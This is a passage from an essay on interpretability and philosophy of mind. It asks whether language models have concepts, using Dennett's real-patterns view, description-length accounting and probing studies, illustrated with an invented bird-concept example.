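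A more serious difficulty is that the network is itself a description of the record. Anyone with the weights and the passages can run the network and reproduce every activation exactly. A model with seven billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 112 billion bits to send. A list of 4,000 activations for each passage, also at 16 bits each, takes 64,000 bits per passage. If a passage itself takes at most a thousand bits, the weights and passages together are shorter than the list after about 1.8 million passages. Past that point, no concept could shorten the description further, because the receiver could already compute every activation from the weights and passages.

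The Game of Life raised the same difficulty, and the defender of real patterns can again exclude running the network from the baseline because it takes too much computation. Dennett gave a similar answer for people. He imagined aliens who could predict every human movement from atomic physics without any idea of belief. They would miss nothing at the level of atoms, but they would lack a pattern that makes prediction far easier. This answer is reasonable, but it means that we can't decide whether a network has a concept by counting bits alone, and must also specify how much computation a description may use.

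### Three savings that are easily confused

"Saving" can refer to three different quantities, depending on what the sender transmits and what the receiver already has. The invented bird example gives a figure for each on the 2,000 held-out passages, before subtracting anything for labels or directions.

| | What the sender transmits | What the receiver already has | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
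| Label saving | the researcher's labels, "bird" or "not bird" | the probe's yes-or-no answers | 1,345 |
| Activation saving | each passage's position along the probe's direction | the labels | 1,566 |
| Behavior saving | whether "feathers" is the likeliest continuation | the labels | 1,391 |

A probe measures the label saving. Listing 2,000 labels takes 2,000 bits, but a receiver who has the answers of a probe that is right 94 percent of the time needs only 655 bits to correct them. This saving shortens the description of the researcher's labels. The real-patterns view is about describing the network, so it requires savings on the network's activations and on its behavior.

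The activation saving follows from the same 94 percent if we assume that the positions of the bird passages and the other passages form two equally wide bell curves. Knowing which curve a passage belongs to then saves about 0.78 bits per passage when describing its position. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the exact position would save the same amount on the label. The label saving in the table is smaller only because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how far the passage lies from the threshold.

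There are still two reasons to require an activation saving from a researcher who already has a good probe. First, the sender has to state all 4,000 of the direction's numbers, which the researcher doesn't have to count when she uses her probe. At 8 bits each, they take 32,000 bits, and the activation saving makes up for this only after about 41,000 passages. Second, the receiver may need the activations only to within some tolerance, just as Dennett allowed that we may not care about every dot in a frame. A concept that shifts the activations by less than this tolerance saves nothing, although a very precise probe might read it perfectly. With a tolerance, then, the activation saving indicates whether the concept makes a sizable difference to what the network computes.

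The behavior saving illustrates why a concept has to save bits across many inferences to justify attributing it. "Feathers" is the most likely continuation for 970 of the 2,000 passages, and listing these outcomes takes 1,999 bits. The list takes only 608 bits for a receiver who knows that "feathers" is the most likely continuation for 930 of the 1,000 bird passages and 40 of the 1,000 others. But the labels take another 2,000 bits, so the description that uses the concept is 609 bits longer than the plain list, and on this question alone there is no reason to attribute BIRD.

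If the researcher also asks about eggs and gets the same rates, the sender sends the labels once and uses them for both questions, for a net saving of about 780 bits. With ten such questions, the net saving is about 11,900 bits. A memorized link between penguins and feathers would not produce this result, since it would help with only one of the ten.

These figures assume a baseline that treats the ten answers as unrelated. An ideal code would use the first few answers to identify which of two groups a passage belongs to, and then predict the rest from that. Compared with such a code, a label that splits the passages in half could save at most one bit per passage, which is the same as the one bit needed to record it. The defender's best reply is that the ideal code sorts the passages into birds and non-birds and draws conclusions from this, so it uses the concept without naming it and doesn't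 count as a baseline. I think this reply is right, but it makes the verdict depend on when a description counts as using a concept, which can't be decided by counting bits.

### Whether behavior is enough

A real-patterns account could drop the activation saving and rely on behavior alone. Chalmers describes two versions of the philosophical program of *radical interpretation* that differ on this point. Donald Davidson's interpreter works out what a person believes, wants and means from the person's behavior. David Lewis's interpreter works these out from all the physical facts about the person, including facts about the brain. Nobody has ever had all the physical facts about a human being, but a researcher with full access to a language model comes close to having the same kind of evidence about the model.

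In Dennett's best-known example of using behavior as the test for belief, the designer of one chess program says that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is useful because an opponent can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. No single instruction produces this tendency; it results from many instructions working together. If the test required finding the belief inside the program, the opponent would have to give up an accurate and useful prediction.

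The story is less helpful for concepts. A chess program has to keep track of where its queen is and how queens move, so something inside it represents the queen, though nothing inside it represents the whole thought. The story supports attributing a belief to a system that has no separate internal state for it, but leaves open whether a system could have the concept QUEEN without any internal state that tracks queens.

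Interpretationists find further support in the way language models use new names. Suppose a user describes an animal that nobody has written about, and the model names it "the marsh tindle" and uses the name consistently throughout a long conversation. The model can't have copied the link between the name and the animal from earlier texts. An interpretationist can explain the behavior by saying that the model intends to use the name for that animal, without looking for the intention in any particular neuron. The name refers to the animal partly because the user's description had already picked it out, but a new name is still useful for testing a concept. If the description implies that a tindle is a bird but never mentions feathers, a researcher can ask the model whether tindles have them.

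### The exchange over grammar

The fullest published discussion of real patterns in language models concerns grammar. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguistic structure is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, both in people and in models.

Futrell and Mahowald's main example is the agreement of verbs with their subjects. In a 2025 preprint of their article, they show results for GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are". The model gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one in every case with a plural subject and in 79 percent of cases with a singular subject. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85 percent of the time. In a footnote, Futrell and Mahowald treat the underlying competence of both people and models as a real pattern. Researchers observe only performance, including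 errors, and posit competence to explain it. The agreement rule corresponds to the bar code in Dennett's frames, and the errors correspond to the noise.

The network's internal workings may match this rule only roughly. Futrell and Mahowald expect many messy processes to produce it, with no component that neatly matches "grammatical subject". They think it would be a mistake to conclude that grammatical subjects don't exist and to describe only the circuits. A theory that described only the circuits might be perfectly accurate, like the aliens' physics, but it would have what Dennett calls "cumbersomeness, lack of generality, and unwanted detail".

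They also use compression to explain why language models succeed. A model that learns to predict the next token has to find a compressed representation of the text so far. This is possible only if the text has structure, as with the decimal expansion of 3227/555, which is 5.8144144144… with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can tell that the millionth decimal is a 4 without working out the ones before it. There is no such shortcut for the digits of pi.

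In their view, a pattern can be real even if no one finds a mechanism for it, but finding one would be informative. They imagine finding a neuron whose value is positive if and only if one word *c-commands* another (c-command is a relation between positions in a sentence's tree structure). This would be good evidence that the relation is useful for processing English and that a network can learn it without it being built in. Not finding such a neuron would be much harder to interpret. The researchers might have used the wrong method, the model might not need the relation even though people do, or neither might need it.

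In their commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman welcome the use of real patterns but object that Futrell and Mahowald never say whether the patterns are in linguistic output or in cognition. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky look for patterns in cognition, but language models learn from linguistic output, and engineers built them to predict tokens rather than to reveal how people think.

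Nefdt and Ladyman also suspect that Futrell and Mahowald have reversed the levels. In the Game of Life, simple, exact rules are at the bottom, and complicated patterns such as gliders emerge from them. In Futrell and Mahowald's picture, the network's messy processes are at the bottom, and the neat rules of grammar emerge from them. If language were like Life, formal grammar would be at the bottom, and the statistical regularities would emerge from it. Nefdt and Ladyman don't insist on this, and allow that people might have both kinds of architecture, or that linguists might need several incompatible models for different purposes, as climate scientists do.

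Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Beliefs are a standard example of real patterns, and their basis in the brain is notoriously complex. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to a given belief. Dennett pointed out that we believe things we have never thought about, such as that the moon is not made of cheese. Attributing beliefs is still useful for prediction, and Futrell and Mahowald think that the objects of linguistic theory are real in the same way.

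This answers the complaint about levels, because Dennett's criterion compares a description with the data and does not require the lower level to be simpler or neater than the higher one. The reply does less to settle where the patterns are, which matters a great deal for concepts. English texts about birds often mention feathers, so there is a bird pattern in the texts. A model that reproduced the statistics of those texts would show the same pattern in its output, and a critic could say that the concept belongs to the people who wrote the texts rather than to the model.

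The code-length version partly answers this objection. The record it describes comes from one network, and the researcher can choose inputs about tindles and other invented animals, for which no existing text supplies the answer. If BIRD still shortens the record, the network at least extends the pattern to new cases. An activation saving would be further evidence that the pattern is in the network, because nobody wrote the activations down for the model to copy.

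### Patterns and algorithms

In his commentary *Keeping it real*, Raphaël Millière agrees that linguistic structure is a real pattern but also wants to know how the network works inside. He says that many stable statistical regularities count as real patterns, whereas a linguistic theory usually describes an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for building and transforming representations. Two networks might produce the same pattern of verb agreement by different procedures, and calling the pattern real wouldn't tell them apart.

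Millière proposes to find the procedure by editing activations. A researcher runs the model on a sentence with a singular subject, replaces part of its activations with those from a sentence with a plural subject, and checks whether the verb changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Critics could object that any network implements any algorithm if the mapping between them is complicated enough. Millière would therefore allow only fairly simple mappings and require the algorithm to predict what happens under new edits and on unfamiliar kinds of input.

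Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for such experiments but doubt that the answers will be so clear. A researcher whose method is too flexible can find structure that isn't there. And if linguistic competence required a circuit that implements a rule exactly, brains would lack it too, since they are distributed systems and many of their computations are approximate. Futrell and Mahowald expect that linguists may have to accept answers that are a matter of degree.

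For BIRD, the activation saving lies between these positions. It requires the concept to help describe something inside the network, which the queen example doesn't, but it doesn't require the network to carry out a particular series of steps, as Millière's proposal does. The concept could show up in one direction, in several, or in a different arrangement at each layer, as long as stating where it shows up takes less description than the concept saves. A concept spread over thousands of unrelated places in the network would fail this test even if the network's answers about birds were excellent. Someone who follows Dennett on the queen will think this is too strict and settle for the behavior saving, but the stricter version keeps the advantage of two separate sources of evidence.

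### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

Some philosophers accept that attributing beliefs to a model is useful but hesitate to say that the model has any. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems people talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. On his view, which he calls *quasi-interpretivism*, a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behavior is interpretable as that of a system that believes *p*, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

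An interpretationist would define belief itself the way Chalmers defines "quasi-belief". Chalmers offers his definition only as a stipulation about that term, because most philosophers don't think that the right kind of behavior is enough for belief. He considers quasi-beliefs easy to have. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them if it stores a map of the apartment, since we can interpret it as believing that the apartment has a certain shape and wanting to cover all of it.

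A researcher could likewise accept every figure in the bird example and conclude only that the model has a quasi-concept of birds. The real-patterns view holds that there is nothing more to having the concept. Both sides would expect the same activations and the same answers, so no experiment of the kind described here could decide between them. They disagree about whether "Does it really have the concept?" is still an open question after the measurements are made.

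Congdon thinks quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute to be of much use. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about its user, although it seems very different from a modern language model. The code-length test at least separates the two by degree. A few fixed rules for turning a user's statements into questions describe ELIZA's behavior almost completely, so also attributing a desire to it makes the description little or no shorter. No comparably short list of rules is available for a language model.

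Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, for example by telling it to play a villain. This is a fair worry about many beliefs, but concepts may be more stable. Suppose a user tells the model to give the wrong answer to every question about feathers, so it denies that birds have them and says that trucks do. The reversed answers still sort the passages into the same groups. Once the receiver knows about the instruction, the labels save as many bits as before.

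## How much decodability is required

The bird researcher's first evidence was a probe that classified 94 percent of new passages correctly. Whether that is enough depends on how accurately someone could classify the passages without the concept, how powerful the probe was and how much data it was trained on.

### Why no percentage can be the threshold

A probe's accuracy shows that a classifier of that kind can recover the labels from the activations. In the bird example, a classifier that detected only flying would score 90 percent, so the probe is only four points better than a crude proxy.

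In real texts, too, the words alone can be enough for a probe to detect a concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether short passages were about ambition. They wrote the passages in pairs with the same sentence structure, so that the structure would not reveal the answer. In Llama-3-8B, a probe reading the last token was right 91 percent of the time at a middle layer and 92 percent at the final one. But a probe was still right 87 percent of the time when it read only the average of the vectors that the model assigns to individual words before its first layer processes them. Most of the probes' success therefore required only the words, regardless of their order.

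The kind of probe and where the researcher applies it also matter. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, had language models steer an agent through a grid and trained probes to predict which of four possible moves came next from activations in the model's written reasoning. Guessing would score 25 percent. For one model, at positions that seemed likely to carry information about direction, a linear probe scored 50 percent and a small neural network 62 percent. At random positions in the same layer, the two probes scored 32 and 35 percent.

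*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how powerful a probe should be. Some want the simplest possible probe, so that its success can be attributed to the network. Others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. Counting bits avoids this choice by allowing any probe but adding bits for its complexity.

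### The price of a probe

Suppose the researcher wants to send the labels of *N* passages, half of them about birds, to a receiver who already has the activations. Without a probe, she needs *N* bits. With one, she has to state the probe's weights and then correct its errors. A standard rule charges ½ · log₂(*N*) bits per weight, because *N* examples typically determine a weight only to within an error proportional to 1/√*N*, and further digits would be wasted. For a linear probe with 4,096 weights, one for each number in Llama-3-8B's activation vectors, the code length is

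*L = 4,096 · ½ · log₂(N) + N · H(e)*

where *e* is the probe's error rate and *H* is the entropy formula from Dennett's frames.

If the probe is right 95 percent of the time on 10,000 passages, correcting its errors takes about 2,864 bits and its weights take about 27,200. The total is about three times the 10,000 bits of the plain list. On 100,000 passages, the corrections take about 28,600 bits and the weights about 34,000, for a total of about 62,700 bits against the list's 100,000. The probe and its corrections become shorter than the list at around 44,000 passages, although the network is the same throughout.

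A smaller probe can do better on 10,000 passages even if it makes more mistakes. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the activations to their main directions of variation, which requires no labels, and trained probes on only a few of these directions. The table applies the figures above to these probes' accuracies for ambition at the last layer of Llama-3-8B.

| Weights | Accuracy | Bits for errors | Bits for weights | Total for 10,000 labels |
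|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73% | 8,400 | 100 | 8,500 |
| 40 | 84% | 6,300 | 300 | 6,600 |
| 80 | 88% | 5,300 | 500 | 5,800 |
| 4,096 | 92% | 4,000 | 27,200 | 31,200 |

The largest of the four probes is the most accurate, but it is the only one that gives a longer code length than using no probe.

It seems wrong, though, to count so many bits for the large probe when the exact values of most of its weights hardly matter. *Online coding* avoids this by never sending the weights. The sender and the receiver agree in advance on the type of probe, its starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits a first batch of labels at one bit each. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until the receiver has all the labels. The receiver also ends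 up with the trained probe, having trained it on labels that the sender had to send anyway.

Here is how this might go for BIRD, with an invented learning curve and a code that is ideal for each batch's error rate.

| Labels sent | Labels already used for training | Accuracy on the new labels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 70% | 88 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 78% | 152 |
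| 401–800 | 400 | 84% | 254 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 88% | 423 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 1,600 | 91% | 698 |
| 3,201–6,400 | 3,200 | 93% | 1,171 |
| 6,401–10,000 | 6,400 | 94% | 1,179 |

The total is 4,065 bits, less than half of the plain list. If the final probe is right 95 percent of the time, someone who had it from the start would have needed only 2,864 bits. The remaining 1,200 bits or so are due to learning the probe, and are far fewer than the 27,200 we got by counting a fixed number of bits per weight. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proved that a difference of this kind is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, if the code for the weights takes into account which weights the training procedure tends to produce.

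The proxy is still the right comparison. A receiver who knows which passages mention flying needs about 4,690 bits to correct the proxy's errors. The probe saves almost 6,000 bits compared with the plain list, but only about 625 compared with the proxy. The saving over the proxy is real, but much smaller than "94 percent" suggests.

### Control tasks and probing by code length

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made prominent the worry that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, encode parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they made up a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary got a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. A probe can learn such labels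 only by memorizing them word by word.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two scores *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network, so the more powerful probe's high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

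Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with code length. They used the online code described above, and also a code that states the weights explicitly but uses few bits for those whose exact values don't matter. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, at 96.3 against 93.7 percent. But the online code took 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the tasks the wrong way round because it doesn't measure how much the probe had to memorize. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking eight times and code length never did.

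Both methods are still in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), for instance, measures decodability by selectivity as it follows twelve concepts through a model's training. But later work has refined both methods and exposed weaknesses in them.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that the network can't contain the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after a different type of probe reached 74 percent on a control task, even though other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Activations that identify the word "dog" contain what a probe needs to look up dog's random label, so a high control score isn't due to the probe alone. A control also has to match the available shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*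 (2026), the shortcut was an activation's position in the model's written reasoning, because transplanting early activations into another run worked more often. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of their main probes still did better on the true labels.

Code length has a different weakness. Its ranking of two representations can reverse as the dataset grows, as Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Suppose one representation contains the right answer with occasional errors, while another contains raw data from which a probe can learn to work out the answer perfectly, given enough examples. The first has the shorter code on a small dataset, and the second on a large one. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing in advance how good a probe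 has to be, and counting only the extra bits it uses, compared with a probe already that good, until it reaches that level. If the bird researcher sets the level at 94 percent accuracy, her probe needs about 790 bits on this measure, and sending more passages at that accuracy adds nothing.

The most useful refinement for the real-patterns view makes the baseline explicit. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between a *floor*, which is what some chosen simple information about the input already predicts, and a *ceiling*, which is what the whole input could predict. The meaningful figure is how much of the gap the probe covers:

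*share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

Garg tested this on small networks trained to combine the results of several studies, where the floor and ceiling are known exactly. When the type of data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because there was less to find in the new data. The share recovered was 78 percent before the change and 82 percent after it, so the lower score did not mean that the network's representation had deteriorated. Garg also reexamined four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth and the demographics of their users. Some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

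Predicting the BIRD label from flying alone saves 0.53 bits per label, which is the floor. The ceiling is 1 bit, because the passages determine the label. The probe with 94 percent accuracy saves 0.67 bits, 0.14 more than flying does, so it recovers about 30 percent of the 0.47 bits between the floor and the ceiling.

### Equally accurate probes that measure different things

Beating the proxy's accuracy still doesn't show that a probe ignores the proxy. In November 2026, Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gave a simple proof. Let *T* be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, let *N* be the same for a proxy, and compare the scores

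*s₁ = T* and *s₂ = T + 0.5 · N*

Under *s₂*, every text with the concept scores at least 1 and every text without it scores at most 0.5. So *s₂* separates the texts perfectly, as the other score does, but *s₂* also changes whenever the proxy does.

Klein then measured how common this is in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One test used restaurant reviews, with opinion of the service as the concept and opinion of the food as the proxy. Others used biographies of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the proxy, and product reviews, with either negation or first-person wording as the proxy. In the main condition, the proxy agreed with the concept in 90 percent of the training texts. Klein trained dozens of linear probes for each test, kept those statistically as good as the best, and applied them to texts edited so that only the proxy changed. Klein used two other language models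 to check the edits.

For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between bad and good service, depending on the probe. For the biographies, changing only the gender moved the occupation score by 9 to 42 percent of the distance between surgeon and nurse. These probes were equally accurate, so the researcher could not have used accuracy to decide which to trust. Among the competitive probes, more accurate ones relied on the proxy less in some tests and more in others.

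The effect came mostly from the training data. First-person wording has no natural connection with whether a product review is negative, but probes relied on it once Klein had built the correlation into their training texts. When the proxy and the concept were uncorrelated in training, the systematic effect mostly disappeared. Klein also got better probes by first removing the proxy's directions from the activations and choosing among probes by their accuracy on texts where proxy and concept disagree. In Qwen, this reduced the effect from 69 to 34 percent for the restaurant reviews and from 22 to 3 percent for the biographies, with little change in accuracy. The exact percentages are uncertain because the language models that checked the edits sometimes disagreed, but the differences between equally accurate probes are large.

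The bird researcher's data have this flaw, since flying agrees with the label in 90 percent of her passages. She can at least rule out that her probe detects only flying, because a pure flying detector would get 200 of her 2,000 held-out passages wrong. Her probe makes only 120 errors, so it gets at least 80 of those 200 right. She could test how much it still relies on flying by replacing "the gull flew to the harbor wall" with "the gull walked to the harbor wall" and seeing how much the score changes. Better still, she could retrain the probe on equal numbers of passages from all four cells of her table.

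### Predicting the activations from the concept

These refinements all concern the label saving. An activation saving requires predicting the activations from the label instead. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that neuroscientists routinely work in both directions. An encoder has to account for the activations as a whole, including everything irrelevant to the label, which a decoder ignores.

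Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, built such an *encoding probe* for networks that process text and speech. They described each moment of the input by sets of features, such as the speaker's identity, the speech sound or the word's grammatical role, and fitted a linear model that predicts the network's activations from all of them. They then removed one set of features, refitted the model and measured how much more of the variation in the activations it failed to explain:

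*contribution of c = unexplained variance without c − unexplained variance with c*

This has the same form as the saving *S = L₀ − L_c*. The baseline is the model without the concept, and it already contains any proxies the researcher has thought of. If mentions of flying and the individual words predict the activations just as well without the label "bird", BIRD adds nothing, however easily a probe can decode it. The contributions of different concepts can also be compared, unlike decoding accuracies. In one speech network, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent, but the speech sounds explained more of the activations.

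Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar in BERT might only be recognizing words. Shen and colleagues also used the method to test this, and found that grammatical features improved the prediction of BERT's activations even when the prediction already used each word's identity and meaning. The word features contributed more, but a set of features can contribute more simply because it is larger. In one speech network, cutting the word features from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to 57 percent of its original value. A code-length version of the method would count the extra numbers against the larger set, which is a reason to prefer it to explained variance.

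### Decodability, shape, ownership and use

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues come closest to applying the whole test in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (November 2026). They gave three language models addition and multiplication problems with numbers up to 99 and examined the activations just before the answer. They chose 108 concepts, such as the digits of the two numbers, the carry and the last digit of the answer, and analyzed each one in five layers, preparing the activations in three different ways.

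Kumar and colleagues first tested decodability by checking whether the average activation changes with the concept's value by more than chance. They then tested whether the activations form a particular shape as the value changes, such as a line, a circle or a *ribbon*, which is a helix whose radius grows or shrinks. This second test works like an encoding probe, since it predicts activations from the concept. It also compares code lengths. They scored each shape by the probability it gives to the activations, averaged over all the ways of fitting it, and the negative logarithm of that probability is a code length in bits. They accepted a shape only if it saved at least about 7 bits compared with a smooth curve.

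In the third step, they removed the directions belonging to related concepts and fitted the shapes again. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 depends entirely on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the last digit might belong to the product 21 instead. They call a shape *owned* if the evidence for it gets stronger after the removal, and *inherited* otherwise. Finally, they replaced the activations' values in the directions the shape occupies with average values or with values from another problem, and checked whether the answer changed.

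Before any special preparation, 89 percent of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept were decodable. Across all three preparations, 1,330 cases reached the ownership test, and the shape was owned in 253 of them, or 19 percent. 46 cases passed all four tests. Owned shapes were no more likely than inherited ones to affect the answer.

The figure of 46 comes from strict rules. A shape counts as inherited if it loses even a little of its evidence when the related concepts are removed, and so does a concept that the network represents as a combination of others. Dennett's criterion is more lenient, because an inherited pattern is still a pattern. But the result shows how much the baseline matters. Someone who has already described the activations in terms of the product 21 gains little from adding its last digit, even though a probe can read that digit well.

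### A property that explains almost none of the activations

Shen and colleagues found that information can be decodable from a network's activations while explaining very little about them. They fine-tuned a speech network to recognize speakers. Its top layers then contained almost nothing but speaker identity, and speech sounds barely helped to predict the activations there. A probe could still identify the sounds from these layers much better than chance.

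Whether the speech sounds are a real pattern in those layers depends on the tolerance allowed in describing the activations. If the description must be exact, the sounds pass easily, however faint their trace, but a tolerance can make the saving disappear. Along a direction in which the activations have variance *v*, and with a permitted mean squared error of *D*, an ideal code for bell-shaped data spends

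*½ · log₂(v / D)* bits

when *v* is greater than *D*, and nothing otherwise. If *v* is a hundred times *D*, that is about 3.3 bits per passage, and a concept that predicts the position can save some of them. If *v* is smaller than *D*, the sender leaves the direction out and the concept saves nothing.

Allowing some error is better for concepts, since otherwise every trace of the input that survives in the network would count as a concept. But the allowed error, *D*, shouldn't be arbitrary. Later layers can amplify a small difference, so a direction with little variance may still decide the output. A sensible rule is to allow any error that leaves the network's later behavior nearly unchanged. A faint property then counts if the network is sensitive to it, and researchers have to look at the outputs to judge decodability.

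### A property that only a non-linear probe can read

A linear probe can't extract all the information in a language model. Hewitt and Liang found a modest example in ELMo when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on grammatically. Their simplest probe reached 89.0 percent accuracy, and a small neural network reached 92.3 percent. When they adjusted the probes to memorize less, this network no longer did better than the simplest probe, but a network with one more layer still scored 92.8 percent against the simplest probe's 91.0. They concluded that the simplest probe can't extract some information about sentence structure.

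In a more extreme, invented case, passages have a certain property exactly when their activations have the same sign along two directions, both positive or both negative. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, a linear probe does no better than guessing, but multiplying the two positions gives the right answer every time. This rule still passes the code-length test, although it needs two directions instead of one. Even with 5 percent errors and the full number of bits counted for each weight, it would take about 96,700 bits to encode 100,000 labels, slightly fewer than the plain list. Shen and colleagues' linear encoding probe, however, would miss the property, because the average activation is the same with and without it.

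But such rules also find properties that are unimportant to the network. Suppose that one direction records whether a passage mentions water and another records whether it is in the past tense. A non-linear probe could then detect passages that have both features or neither. It would be odd to credit the network with a concept of these passages just because it represents water and tense. The baseline deals with this case because a description that already includes water and tense lets the receiver work out the combined label, so adding the label saves no bits. If the network treats such passages alike, for instance by giving them a distinctive continuation, the combined label can save bits in describing its behavior.

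A defender of the real-patterns view therefore has no reason to insist on linear probes, but should count a nonlinear probe's extra complexity against it and compare the result with a description that uses the simpler parts. The defender must also count the computation that decoding takes. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in code, which contains all the information about the enemy's plan but is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

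### What a probe contributes to the verdict

If the real-patterns view requires an activation saving, it also requires some decodability, because a label can't help to describe the activations unless they carry information about it. The concept must be decodable enough that, on passages the probe hasn't seen, the code with the probe is shorter than the best code without the concept. For BIRD, the code with the probe must beat a code that uses flying, and also one that uses any better proxy someone proposes. Her 625 bits meet the first of these requirements. If behavior alone is enough, as Dennett's chess program example suggests, decodability is useful evidence but not a requirement.

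Failure to decode a concept is weaker evidence than success. A researcher who tried Dimofte and colleagues' linear probe only at random positions might have concluded that the model had hardly any information about its next move. A successful probe also gives the researcher a specific direction to describe, which is the *L(place)* of the code-length formula, and a specific place to intervene.

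## How much generalization is required

The bird researcher tested her probe on new passages, but she took them from the same collection as the training passages. In both sets, nine out of ten bird passages mention flying. She can therefore expect the probe to score about 94 percent on more passages like these. To learn whether it detects birds or only a proxy, such as mentions of flying, she needs passages in which one appears without the other.

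### When the proxy fails

She writes 2,000 new passages, 500 for each cell of her earlier table. The birds that don't fly now include kiwis and ostriches as well as penguins, and the flying things that aren't birds include bats and moths as well as airliners. The probe answers "bird" this often:

| | Mentions flying | Does not mention flying |
|---|---|---|
| About a bird | 480 of 500 | 120 of 500 |
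| Not about a bird | 380 of 500 | 20 of 500 |

The probe classifies 1,200 of the 2,000 passages correctly, or 60 percent. It still does well on flying gulls and parked trucks, but it gets only 24 percent right when the passage is about a bird that doesn't fly or a flying thing that isn't a bird. In the original test it got at least 40 percent of such passages right, because most of them were about penguins and airliners, which had also appeared in training.

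Suppose someone still trusts the probe and bets on each of its answers with 95 percent confidence. In the code that goes with this confidence, a right answer costs −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits, and a wrong one costs −log₂(0.05), or about 4.32 bits. The average cost per passage is

*0.6 · 0.07 + 0.4 · 4.32 ≈ 1.77 bits*

Guessing without the probe takes only 1 bit per label. At this level of confidence, the probe has to be right about 78 percent of the time to match guessing. Lowering the confidence to 60 percent would take 0.97 bits, 0.03 fewer than guessing, but nobody could have known to choose 60 percent without first seeing some of the new labels.

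The probe's answers agree with "mentions flying" on 1,720 of the new passages, or 86 percent. Knowing whether a passage mentions flying saves about 0.42 bits in describing the probe's answer, while knowing whether it is about a bird saves 0.03. The real pattern along this direction is therefore the proxy, "mentions flying", because BIRD is not useful for predicting the probe's answers.

The researcher was right to include all four kinds of passage. If she had tested only passages about flightless birds and flying non-birds, a probe that detected the *absence* of flying would have scored 100 percent. Klein warns about this problem when using such conflicting cases as a stress test.

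A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. If she retrains the probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of animal, and it classifies 95 percent of new animals of each kind correctly, the problem was her first training set. She can also repeat her behavioral test. If the model continues "Its body has a covering of" with "feathers" after passages about kiwis but not after passages about bats, it distinguishes birds from other animals somewhere, even though her first probe did not.

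### A summary and a basis for prediction

The first probe did compress the original labels, and the new passages don't change that. "Passages that mention flying are mostly about birds" is a short, true summary of the original collection, so it picks out a real pattern in those data by Dennett's bare criterion. But people attribute concepts to a model to predict what it will do with untried inputs, so a defender of the view has good reason to add Ladyman and Ross's requirement that the pattern hold in further data.

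A network can change from summarizing a sample to generalizing beyond it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then suddenly does well on new ones too after much more training. The network's complexity, measured for instance by its minimum description length, rises while it memorizes and falls just as it starts to generalize. Here the network is doing the compressing, rather than a researcher describing it, but the result suggests that shorter descriptions and success on new cases often go together.

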